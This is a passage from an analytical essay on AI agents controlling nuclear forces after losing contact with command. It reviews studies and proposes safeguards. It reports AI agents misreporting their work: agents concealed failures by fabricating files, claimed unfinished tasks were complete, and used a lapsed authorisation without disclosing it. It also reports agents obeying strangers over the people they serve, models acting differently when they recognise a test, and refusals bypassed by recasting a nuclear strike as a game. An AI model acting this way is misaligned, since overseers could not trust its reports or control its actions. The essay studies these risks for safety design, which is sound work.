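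Models can also be too obedient. *PAVE* (2026), a study of rule-breaking in simulated societies, describes an experiment in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 played participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience studies. The models gave a stranger increasing electric shocks when an authority told them to, as many of Milgram's human participants had. Milgram's work is so famous that the models may have reproduced accounts of it. But a regional system that obeyed as readily under the American orders that Clifford corrected in 1968 would have attacked China for something the Soviet Union had done.

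### Withdrawn permission, missing data and long tasks

An agent can use a permission even when it has information that the permission has lapsed. In one case from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, an agent cited a lapsed authorisation to obtain an immediate benefit and did not disclose that it had lapsed. The researchers had given the agent an incentive to do this. Across all three types of task in the benchmark, agents deceived more often with an incentive than without one.

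In an arsenal, the mission itself could supply the incentive. The authorisation in this case was real, so a check that only confirmed that it existed would have passed it. Similarly, a digital signature on a launch order would still be genuine after the capital withdrew the order. The safeguard has to be outside the agent, for example in equipment that rejects expired permissions whatever the agent reports.

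AI agents may also hide that they are missing information. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 models as subordinates under constraints that hindered their tasks. The agents typically concealed their failures by guessing results, replacing unavailable sources with others, or fabricating files without saying so. Changing the instructions helped only a little. A regional system that had lost its satellite data might likewise report an estimate as an observation. Other regions voting on whether an attack had happened would then count that estimate as evidence.

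Agents have behaved similarly in longer trials. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents for two weeks, sometimes with hostile intent. The agents obeyed strangers who had no authority over them and gave those strangers confidential information. One agent damaged an email system while trying and failing to delete confidential information, and several reported tasks as complete when they were not. An enemy could easily use false orders to make an agent that obeys strangers stand down or fire.

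Drift, in which an agent departs further from its instructions as a task goes on, is harder to show. A longer task gives an agent more chances to break a rule even if it is as reliable at the end as at the start. An agent that respects a limit in 99.9 per cent of its decisions has a 37 per cent chance of respecting it in all of 1,000 decisions. Demonstrating drift requires evidence that the rate of violations per decision rises over time, which a list of incidents from a two-week trial cannot provide.

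Drift is still plausible. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, so software that runs one for weeks has to shorten or discard older material, which might include its orders. Payne deliberately gave his models a memory in which opponents' recent moves counted heavily and older ones faded, except for major betrayals. Builders could always include a regional system's standing orders in the text it works from, but its interpretation of them might still change in response to later events.

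### Shared errors and scattered choices

A vote among regional systems protects against a false launch only if they do not all make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The models they tested agreed more often than chance would predict. Agreement was substantially higher for models that shared a developer or a base architecture, and for models that were individually accurate.

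A state that bought the best model from each of several developers would therefore get systems that made fewer errors but were more likely to make the same ones. The measure may overstate the problem somewhat, because Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the right one and better models choose them for that reason. How far the result applies to missile warnings is unknown.

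Jensen and colleagues also found that seven of their eight models, which came from American and Chinese developers, chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Perhaps the models had learned from similar writing about North Korea. The models otherwise differed widely, and 27 of the 28 possible pairs gave significantly different answers about escalation.

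Copies of a single model did not reliably agree with each other. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. Five regional systems running that model, with the same orders and reports, would be in much the same position as those five runs. Some disagreements were small, such as a conventional threat in four runs and conventional force in the fifth. The researchers also shuffled the options and used a setting that makes answers vary, and a state could avoid both. But they cite earlier work in which rewording a military scenario changed a model's decisions, and reports from two regions would never be worded identically.

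Copies of one model could share a mistaken tendency and still make different choices when they had to act. A vote among them would not catch the shared mistake, and their different choices would spoil any common plan.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, adding players raised the chance of war by 16.3 percentage points. Some of the increase may simply reflect the larger number of players who could attack, since the game ended as soon as anyone did. If each player independently had a 10 per cent chance of attacking, a third player would raise the chance of war from 19 to 27 per cent. When the agents could communicate, simultaneous first strikes were less likely, and a larger share of the remaining wars began with an attack by one side. The players represented rivals, so the figures do not apply directly to the commands of one state, but commands cut off from each other would lose the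 same kind of communication.

Models also escalated when they played against copies of themselves. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 escalated quickly and finished their game in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne takes the first game as a sign that credible threats can speed up a conflict. But the two pairs played different scenarios, so the difference may be due as much to the scenario as to the model.

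### How far to trust the simulations

All the agents in the wargames were playing a role, and how researchers present that role affects what a model does. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game over an invented resource called "oranium". Jensen and colleagues report that some of them recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. In their own study, adding sentences about national survival and nuclear strikes raised the rate of nuclear choices for three of eight models.

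The refusals are less reassuring than they look, because a state could avoid them with a similar change of wording. The agents' behavior in the game may therefore be closer to what a deployed system would do.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title. The direction of the effect is hard to predict. A model might be more careful in a test than in service because its training rewarded good behaviour in tests, or more reckless because no one can die in a simulation. Researchers therefore cannot correct for this by simply adjusting their results up or down.

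The chat models in these experiments are stand-ins for military systems that outsiders cannot test. The comparison has some basis, since Stanford HAI reported in 2024 that companies including Palantir and Scale AI were already building decision-making systems on language models for the US military. But a developer working on nuclear forces could retrain the model, give it fewer options and check its choices with ordinary software. Those changes might remove the behaviour that worries researchers, but retraining might also remove a chat model's reluctance to escalate. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games came from training on human preferences, though he cannot prove it from outside OpenAI.

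Few of the experiments compare models with people. Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Nobody has published such a comparison for Payne's game, so it is hard to tell whether human players would have been just as reckless under the same rules.

The small number of games also limits what Payne's results can rule out. Claude Sonnet 4 never chose all-out nuclear war in 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. If those appearances were independent, that record is consistent with a true rate as high as 19 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Newer versions have since replaced the models Payne tested, as he expected.

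### Taking the commander away

None of these experiments gives an agent a commander and then removes the commander partway through. Several leave out one part of that situation.

In the 18 runs of *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), the agents had no outside objective from the start and could do little except observe and communicate. Their behavior settled into patterns that differed by model. A regional system, by contrast, would still have its last objective and its weapons. *PAVE* simulates an authority whose deterrent effect lingers after enforcement stops, but it assumes this persistence, so an experiment would still need to test whether it happens. *PAVE* also describes a study in which groups of GPT-4 agents managing shared resources did better and lasted longer with an elected leader than without one. Regional systems might also benefit from choosing a leader if they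 could still communicate with each other.

| Experiment | Authority above the agent |
|---|---|
| Payne | None, because the agent was the head of state |
| Jensen and colleagues | A state's decision-maker, whom the agent advised |
| Xu and colleagues | A superior, who in one test refused permission or did not answer |
| Guo and colleagues | A user who had assigned the task |
| *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* | None from the start |

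An experiment that filled the gap would begin with a working command. Several agents, each running one region in a simulated war, would report to a commander, ask permission and receive orders for long enough to establish how well they obeyed. At a random moment the commander would stop answering. The researchers would compare at least five versions:

- The commander goes on answering, as a control.
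- The commander falls silent and later returns with an order to stop.
- The agents receive strong evidence that the commander is dead, and nobody takes over.
- A successor appears with valid credentials and a different policy.
- An impostor sends a stop order with invalid credentials.

The standing orders should also vary. Some would require the agents to hold fire if they lost contact, some would permit retaliation, and some would not cover lost contact. The agents in each region would observe a different part of the war. Some runs would use copies of one model, and others would use a mix of different models.

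The main measure would be the share of decisions that broke the commander's limits, before and after the silence began. A jump when the silence began would mean that the agents had complied more because the commander was present than because of the orders. A slow rise afterwards would be drift, provided that the rate in the control runs stayed flat. The researchers would also record how many regions obeyed the genuine stop order, how many obeyed the false one, and whether the agents' reports were true. To find out how much the military setting mattered, they could repeat the experiment with agents that ran sections of a power grid and had the authority to cut off power to a city.

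Researchers would need many runs, because the failures that matter most should be rare. If an agent made no unauthorised launch in 3,000 independent runs, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate in that setting was below about 1 in 1,000. Running five versions 3,000 times each would take 15,000 runs for one model and one set of standing orders, slightly more than Xu and colleagues ran in their whole study.

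## Rules for weapons that lose contact with their commanders

No published experiment removes an AI agent's commander partway through a war, but the Pentagon once wrote a rule for weapons that lose contact with their operators. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, required designers to ensure that certain unmanned weapons would not, if their communications failed, choose and attack targets that "an authorized human operator" had not already selected. The Pentagon left this clause out when it reissued the directive in January 2023, and nothing in the newer text deals with lost contact so directly.

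### What the clause covered

The directive sorts weapons by who chooses the targets. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it can select and engage targets without further human help. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what a person has selected, though it may track targets, rank them or time the shot. The lost-contact clause applied only to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms such as drones.

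The clause, which did not cover the more independent weapons, was probably there to keep the two categories apart. A drone that attacked only its operator's targets while the link worked, but chose its own when the link broke, would turn into an autonomous weapon whenever an enemy jammed it. The clause kept designers from getting such a drone through the ordinary approval process, though three senior officials could still approve a weapon outside the permitted categories.

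The clause also let a weapon keep attacking targets that a person had already chosen. That is sensible for a guided bomb seconds from impact, but planners choose many nuclear targets long before a war. Under a similar rule, a regional system could still destroy the cities already on its list, though it could not add new ones.

### What the 2023 text requires

The closest rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete an attack within the period, area and other constraints its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. If it cannot reach an operator, it must end the attack.

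Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, interprets this in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". The time limit works much like a lease. But a weapon that loses contact within its limits can keep fighting, and a commander could set limits as wide as a whole theatre of war.

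The 2023 text still requires senior review for any weapon with a mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. Because this test depends on intention, it may miss a weapon that was not meant to choose new targets when its link fails but does so anyway. The old clause required a design that would not do this, whatever the designer had intended. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a related gap, in which some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous.

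The reissue also allowed people to be further from some weapons. Under the 2012 text, supervised autonomous weapons were exempt from the senior review if they defended a base or vehicle with people in it. Scharre notes that this kept someone close enough to shut the weapon down by hand. Since 2023, a weapon located elsewhere on a network can also be exempt. Its operators must still be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage, but distant operators need a working link to do so.

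Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises other gaps. The directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA's armed drones, and a senior official can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive also exempts mines, cyber weapons and systems that are not weapons. The last exemption could matter for an AI-run arsenal, because a lawyer might argue that software that assesses an attack and sends orders is part of command, not a weapon.

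Human Rights Watch also objected that the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control". An official said the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment", which the directive still requires. The difference is clear when a weapon loses contact, because its commander may have used excellent judgment beforehand but can no longer control it.

The directive lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, but it defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. It rejects "never engaging targets" as the way to do this. The Pentagon's answer to the always/never dilemma is reasonable for conventional weapons, but it is harder to say what level of risk would be acceptable for a nuclear weapon.

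President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update the directive again, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment. No revised text appears to be public.

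The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither had become law by 17 November 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### The helicopter that did not fly home

A rule for lost contact is useful only if the weapon follows it. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing more than a tonne, from its air station at Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal reported that the operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The aircraft's software should have brought it back to base. A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said this "did not happen as planned".

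The drone helicopter flew 23 miles the wrong way, into restricted airspace around Washington. Operators took about half an hour to regain control, and the authorities nearly sent fighters after it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course*. The Navy told NBC4 Washington that the aircraft was still about 40 miles from the city, so the danger to the capital was smaller than the headlines suggested.

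The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that the error combined with a user's action. Testers can easily miss a fault that appears only when the link fails and an operator has also made a particular mistake. Even 100 rehearsals without a failure would establish only that the return program failed less than about 3 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence.

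After the default failed, the operators regained control of the helicopter by switching to another ground control station. A regional system whose government had been destroyed might have no second station that could reach it.

Programming a missile to hold fire when it loses contact should be easier than programming a weapon to fly home, because a missile in its silo doesn't need to navigate. But software still has to detect the loss of contact, prevent a launch, and handle an intermittent link. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute proposes that a machine should give up permissions as soon as the evidence supporting them weakens and regain them only slowly. A few seconds of restored signal would then not be enough to reactivate a weapon.

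### What the nuclear states have promised

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, as CSIS noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 reissue. Governments' promises about nuclear weapons are stricter. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their wording.

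| Date | Who | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Advice and execution |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| December 2024 | US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | The use of AI should leave intact the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
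| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| May 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop", "in all cases", for informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use | Advice, execution and ending the war |
| May 2026 | Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | Unspecified |

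These promises share the phrase "human control" but apply it to different steps. Biden and Xi spoke only about the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could keep their promise and still let machines carry out the decision. Section 1638 focuses on execution, requiring human actions to carry out a decision the president has already made. It is a statement of policy about what AI "should not" compromise, and it sets no penalty.

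The American texts from 2024 and 2026 identify the president as the person who decides. Russia's report also mentions strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the report's claim that this approach is "an immutable constant". None of these passages provides for the death of these leaders.

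The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for ending nuclear use, presumably so that a president can stop a war. Read literally, the promise would also forbid an AI system to cease fire on its own when nobody was left to order it to. Human approval should be required for firing and for continuing to fire, but there is much less reason to require it for stopping.

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the principle necessary but "clearly insufficient", and complains that the major nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on how to apply it. American diplomats put similar language into a draft declaration on military AI in 2023, but the published version omitted it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further, urging nuclear states to declare that AI in their command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".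 A government could still claim that a regional system acting on standing orders had not initiated the decision.

North Korea is not among the states whose pledges the Arms Control Association lists, and its 2022 law promises an automatic strike.

### A human in the loop when no human answers

A government's promise to keep a human in the loop becomes ambiguous when a regional system loses contact with everyone who has authority over it. The promise could mean that the system must do nothing, that any surviving officer can approve a launch, or that an order given before the links broke is enough.

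**No action is allowed.** This rule fits the words "in all cases" best and protects against every false alarm in which the leaders are alive but out of touch. But an enemy who cuts the links disarms the force, at least until somebody restores them. Leaders who knew this might fire early in a crisis, or delegate authority to more people while they still could. A state could reduce that pressure with weapons that survive for weeks and successors who can reach them, because the successors could then still order retaliation. If no successor ever appeared, the weapons would never fire, and a government that relies on retaliation being certain would find that hard to accept.

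**Any surviving officer suffices.** India's wording would allow this rule, since it mentions only "human control". But a surviving officer may have no authority to order an attack. Ellsberg described a major in South Korea who felt able to order one himself, and this rule would have counted him as adequate human control. The 2022 statement is harder to satisfy because it concerns "sovereign decisions", which a major cannot ordinarily make. And an officer whose only information came from the regional system would be approving its conclusion with no independent way to check it.

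**An earlier authorisation counts as human control.** A writer in War on the Rocks argues that, for autonomous weapons in general, what matters is the judgment people exercise before deploying a weapon, and that talk of a "loop" falsely implies they supervise every weapon continuously. Nuclear states have relied on the same idea for decades, as in Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders and the British letters of last resort. In June 2022 Britain promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". If a war destroyed the government, a submarine commander could keep that promise only by following the letter, so Britain seems to need to count the letter as human control.

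This test excludes almost nothing. Surikov's fully automatic trigger for Perimeter would pass, because Soviet leaders would have switched it on. A system that launched ten years after the death of the person who authorised it would also pass.

The definitions in Directive 3000.09 suggest one way to narrow it. Under them, an operator can select a particular formation of tanks as a target, but not a general class such as one model of tank. By analogy, an order to strike a named base would be a human choice of target, while an order to strike "whoever attacked us" would leave the choice to the machine. Even if a human named every target, a machine might still have to judge whether an attack had happened, and the definitions do not help with that.

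The American texts are best read as requiring both an authorised decision and a human act to carry it out. A president could make the decision in advance, but a living crew would still have to execute it. The version of Perimeter with duty officers in the bunker would barely meet this standard, while an AI-run arsenal would not, because no human would carry out the launch. States that want their pledges to rule out such an arsenal would have to specify that an earlier authorisation is not enough by itself.

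### Poseidon

Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. President Putin presented it in March 2018. Sea water blocks most radio signals, so the drone may be out of contact for much of its journey. Russia has not said publicly how it would control the drone after launch or whether it could recall it.

The pledges must apply mainly to the launch, since nobody reads them as banning every ballistic missile that its crew cannot recall. A rule that weapons may do nothing while their commanders are out of reach would ban those missiles. Under the same rule, Poseidon could not lawfully explode unless it made contact again near its target, which might give away its position.

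If any officer suffices, the crew that released Poseidon would satisfy the pledge. After that there is no officer on board to reconsider.

If an earlier authorisation counts, Poseidon meets the requirement, because a person chose the target and launched the weapon. It could also have met the Pentagon's old lost-contact clause, since a drone heading for a port an operator had chosen is not selecting a new target.

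A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to cross between continents. To use invented figures, a drone covering 8,000 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour would take 80 hours. The two governments might agree a ceasefire on the first day, and the drone could still destroy a city on the fourth. A pledge that treats the two weapons alike misses this main difference between them. The ability to receive a recall matters far more for the drone, because an authorisation that was sound at launch can be badly out of date by the time it arrives.

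Russia could in theory leave such drones waiting at sea with orders to attack if they received no signal from Moscow. They would then be a fail-deadly system with no people involved at the time of attack, unlike Perimeter, which has officers in a bunker. They would be permitted only under the reading that accepts earlier authorisations. There is no good public evidence that Russia plans this.

### A civilian rule of passivity

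Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, has written a rule for a related problem. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has displaced its legitimate overseers, for example by stealing the model. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist a shutdown.

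Anthropic's rule comes closest to the reading in which a cut-off system does nothing, but it applies when the wrong people take charge. After central command is destroyed, a regional system might have nobody in charge of it. Lost contact is also weak evidence that anyone has been displaced, as the failures in Omaha and aboard B-59 showed. A nuclear version of the rule would need to require the system to stay passive whenever it loses contact, without waiting for it to work out what had happened.

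The rule's main strength is that it limits the harm from a mistaken judgment about who is legitimate. Major Hatanaka decided in 1945 that traitors had misled his emperor, and he tried to seize the palace. An officer following Anthropic's rule could have believed the same thing and stayed in his barracks. A regional system that wrongly concluded its government had fallen would likewise hold fire, so its error would weaken deterrence somewhat but would not destroy any cities.

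A state that wants certain retaliation would object to this loss of deterrence. A chatbot that stops responding mostly inconveniences its users, but an enemy who could make a nuclear force stop responding would gain a great deal, and might do it by faking evidence of a coup. Writing the rule down also does not guarantee that the weapons will follow it. The Fire Scout had an instruction for lost contact and did not follow it, and AI agents in trials have obeyed strangers with no authority over them.

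A passive system also needs a way to return to service, or a lawful successor would inherit weapons that no longer work. The credentials used to reactivate it could be stolen, like the keys that authenticate a stop order.

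## What the cases share, where they differ, and how such systems could be made safer

Few of the forces and machines in the ten cases below would simply have stopped if they had lost their central command.

| Case | Authority | Capability | What counted as losing the centre | Default on silence | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American advance orders, 1959–68 | President, who delegated it to a few commanders | The same commanders | No reply from the president or a successor | Retaliation allowed, and by 1968 apparently required | Bombers yes, missiles no |
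| British letters of last resort | Prime minister, in writing | Submarine crew | Commander satisfied that no government is left | Whatever the letter orders | Not after launch |
| Omaha, 1961 | President, with some delegation to General Power | Strategic Air Command | Silent radars and dead telephone lines | Ready the bombers | Yes |
| B-59, 1962 | Disputed | Captain and crew | Explosions and no word from Moscow | Unclear | No working link |
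| Perimeter | Soviet leaders, then probably duty officers | Command rockets | A nuclear explosion and dead links | Launch, once switched on | None known after the rockets flew |
| North Korea's 2022 law | Kim Jong Un | Unknown | An attack that endangers the command system | Launch | Not specified |
| Iran, 2026 | Supreme leader, with general instructions to units | Revolutionary Guards units | Death of leaders, damaged links | Keep fighting | Poor in March, mostly restored by April |
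| Japan, 1945 | Emperor and cabinet | Field commanders | Japan never lost it | Keep fighting | Yes, over days |
| Fire Scout, 2010 | Operators | The aircraft | Lost radio link | Fly home, which it failed to do | After about half an hour |
| GitHub, 2018 | Primary databases | The same databases | Most of the monitoring program could not reach the main data centre | Appoint new primaries | Only by hand, over days |

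In most of the military cases, officers below the centre had working weapons and some form of permission to use them before contact failed. Perimeter is a partial exception, because the General Staff held back part of the codes until a crisis. The cases differ most in what counted as losing the centre, from Perimeter's strict conditions to a 43-second network break at GitHub.

In the incidents that did not escalate, someone could usually reverse the first response. Power returned his bombers to routine alert, and Savitsky surfaced his submarine. In Japan and Iran, where fighting had already begun, a surviving leader had to order it to end. If an AI ran a country's nuclear forces after the capital was destroyed, its first response might be irreversible, and there might be no leader left to order it to stop.

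### How much of the scenario has happened

| Step | Nuclear forces | Other weapons and machines | AI agents in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The centre hands down authority | American orders, British letters | Iran | Common |
| 2. Contact fails | Omaha, B-59, Warren Air Force Base | Iran, Fire Scout, GitHub | One small test with a superior who did not answer |
| 3. A lower command infers that the centre is gone | Officers suspected an attack at Omaha and perhaps on B-59 | Iran, correctly; GitHub, wrongly | No test |
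| 4. It acts on old orders | Never | Iran's strike on Duqm, probably | An agent used a lapsed authorisation |
| 5. Regions diverge | Never | Iran, GitHub | Copies of one model gave different answers |
| 6. Nobody can recall them | Never | Only in part, as with Onoda and Iran's lost mines | No test |

No nuclear force is known to have gone beyond the third step, and no AI system in charge of real weapons has gone through the last four. Iran's forces, with human officers and conventional weapons, went through the first five in about a week, so the early steps are fairly ordinary. Designers should expect a regional system to lose contact at some point, and probably to misinterpret the silence, so safety depends on what they have arranged for the steps that follow.

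*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) sorts the safeguards that nuclear states have developed into three kinds. Integrity of command means that forces act only on genuine orders. Containment prevents one compromised part from compromising the whole force. Soundness of command means that a second person at the top, or subordinates who can refuse, check the order itself. Torges mainly worries about a hacker, a plotter or a misaligned system seizing command of an automated army. The same safeguards matter when central command has been destroyed, though leaders have different reasons to want them.

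### Codes, leases and a passive default

**Withholding capability.** If the regional systems have no launch codes, they cannot fire weapons because of a mistaken judgement. The United States took a step in this direction after reviewing its nuclear safeguards in the early 1990s. According to *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), the Navy later added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines. However, the codes may be lost if the people who hold them are killed. If the codes exist only in the capital, an enemy can disarm the whole force with one strike, so this choice can weaken deterrence more than any other. A state can keep copies in places likely to survive, but somebody could steal them. It can also release the codes in a crisis, as the Soviet General Staff planned to do, but this removes the safeguard when a false alarm is most likely.

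**Authority that expires or narrows.** A lease keeps a regional system from acting on an order that is weeks old. But it creates a deadline, and deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive in Payne's wargames. An enemy who can jam the links for long enough can also wait for the lease to expire. Narrowing the authority in stages would make the deadline less abrupt. A system might be allowed to strike any listed target on the first day, only forces still attacking it on the second, and nothing on the third. It would lose less authority at each stage, so it would have less reason to strike early. How much this would weaken deterrence depends on whether a successor is likely to appear before the last stage ends.

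Under a passive default, forces hold fire when they lose contact with command. The rule that would have turned General Power's bombers back in 1961 was an early version. Berghofer quotes a 1958 memorandum in which the Air Force chief of staff called it "Fail Safe". A regional system could apply the same default to mobile missiles and also hide them when contact fails. No communications fault could then start a war by itself, although a rival might mistake the movement for preparations to attack. The main drawback is that an enemy who cuts the links also prevents retaliation until they are restored.

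That cost is a safety problem as well as a military one. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, treats a botched attempt to use nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances as a risk alongside accidental and unauthorised use. An adversary may be more willing to attack a country whose nuclear force looks likely to fail when ordered to fire.

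### Officers, successors and separate regions

Each region could require two or three officers to agree before its system can fire. Torges points out that automation removes the subordinates who might question, delay or refuse an order, and this rule would put some of them back. The officers might still approve any launch the system recommended, and an enemy could disable the system by killing them. Choosing them from separate organisations would make collusion harder. France already separates the chain that carries out nuclear orders from the chain that keeps the weapons secure.

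Torges expects leaders to resist checks of this kind because the checks constrain the person in command. A quorum that operated only after central command was destroyed would not constrain a living president, so leaders might accept it more easily. They would still have to accept that some officers will refuse to retaliate.

**Authenticated recall by named successors** would give each regional system a list of people entitled to stop it, in order of precedence, each with a separate key. This would let a war end after the president's death, but an enemy who obtained the list would know whom to kill or capture. Requiring two keys would guard against a stolen one but make a genuine stop order less likely to work. The recall option should weaken deterrence only modestly, because the system would keep following its other orders until somebody stopped it.

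AI might help a recall order get through, because software that finds a working route for a launch order could find one for a recall too. According to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, US Air Force and Space Force officials want AI to help orders reach their destinations quickly and securely, and they insist that a machine alone will never decide on nuclear use.

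**Diverse models and sensors.** Buying models from several companies reduces shared mistakes but does not rule them out, and there may be few companies to choose from. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Better sensors may help more than a second model. Agahi describes how AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or notice when a sensor appears to be malfunctioning. However, regions that use different models are more likely to interpret the same war differently, and engineers have to test each model separately. Using different models weakens deterrence little unless their disagreements delay a response.

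**Limits on takeover.** If an enemy destroys the southern region's system, the northern one could take control of the southern weapons. This would make retaliation more certain, but it would also allow one faulty system to fire the whole arsenal, and it could repeat GitHub's mistake if the southern system were still working behind a broken link. A ban on takeover would confine a fault to one region, but an attacker who destroyed a region's system would then prevent all its weapons from being fired, even the undamaged ones. A compromise would let the northern system block the southern weapons from firing but never fire them itself.

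### Twenty-four hours without the capital

Suppose a state has three regional systems, in the north, east and south. At noon they lose contact with the capital and with one another for 24 hours. In the false decapitation, a software fault has cut the links and the government is unharmed. In the real one, an enemy warhead has destroyed the capital, and a successor who wants a ceasefire reaches a transmitter at the end of the 24 hours.

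In the false-decapitation case with fail-deadly rules, each system launches after two hours without contact from central command if its sensors have also reported a nuclear explosion. During the first hour, an earthquake trips a sensor in the south, and the southern system launches when the two hours are up. The enemy, which had not attacked, retaliates against all three regions. The northern and eastern systems now detect real explosions and have been out of contact for more than two hours, so they launch too. The president was alive throughout but could not stop any of it.

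When central command really is destroyed under fail-deadly rules, the northern and southern systems detect the explosion in the capital and launch at two o'clock. The eastern system misses the explosion but launches when the enemy strikes back. The next day, the successor can offer a ceasefire but has no weapons left to withhold in exchange.

In the false decapitation case, the capital's last six-hour lease allows each system to move and protect its weapons, but not to fire them. The lease expires at six o'clock unless two of the region's three officers renew it. A renewal lets the system carry out its standing orders for another six hours. The officers can also renew a lapsed lease, so a lapse locks the weapons without permanently disabling them.

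When the earthquake trips the southern sensor, the system reports an explosion and requests a renewal. An officer hears the capital's usual programmes on an ordinary radio and refuses, and a colleague agrees. The northern and eastern officers have no reason to renew either. All the weapons lock at six o'clock, and the president issues new leases when the links return. If the first lease had allowed firing, the southern system would have launched at two o'clock, four hours before the lease ran out.

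Suppose the lease lasts six hours and the attack really has destroyed central command. The northern officers confirm the explosion and renew the lease, and their system launches shortly after the six hours end. The attack has killed two of the southern officers, so the southern weapons stay locked. The eastern officers are unsure and wait, though they may change their minds if the enemy responds to the northern launch by striking their region. The successor cannot recall the northern missiles but can still bargain with the southern ones, and perhaps the eastern ones. If the first warhead had been an accident, the enemy would have had six hours to say so on an open radio frequency.

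Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that in a false decapitation each region has a 1 per cent chance of receiving a false report of an explosion. Officers who see only what the system shows them renew the lease after half of these reports, while officers with their own sources renew it after one in twenty. In a real decapitation, suppose each system has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and detecting the explosion, and each officer has a 70 per cent chance of surviving. Two or more officers in a region then survive 78.4 per cent of the time, and they renew the lease in 80 per cent of those cases. The chance that a region retaliates is therefore 0.9 × 0.784 × 0.8, or about 56 per cent.

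| Outcome | Fail-deadly | Lease, officers see only the system's report | Lease, officers have their own sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| False decapitation: at least one region launches | 3% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Real decapitation: at least one region retaliates | 99.9% | 92% | 92% |
| Real decapitation: all three retaliate | 73% | 18% | 18% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the regions are independent, and they exclude launches triggered by the enemy's reply. On this basis, the lease preserves most of the chance of some retaliation but little of the chance of full retaliation. A 92 per cent chance of losing cities would probably deter most attackers. The safety gain depends heavily on the officers' information. Human renewal halves the risk of a wrongful launch if the officers rely on the machine, but reduces it twentyfold if they can check for themselves. Giving them an independent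 source of information, such as an ordinary radio, might therefore improve safety more than a better model would.

### Testing for a war nobody can rehearse

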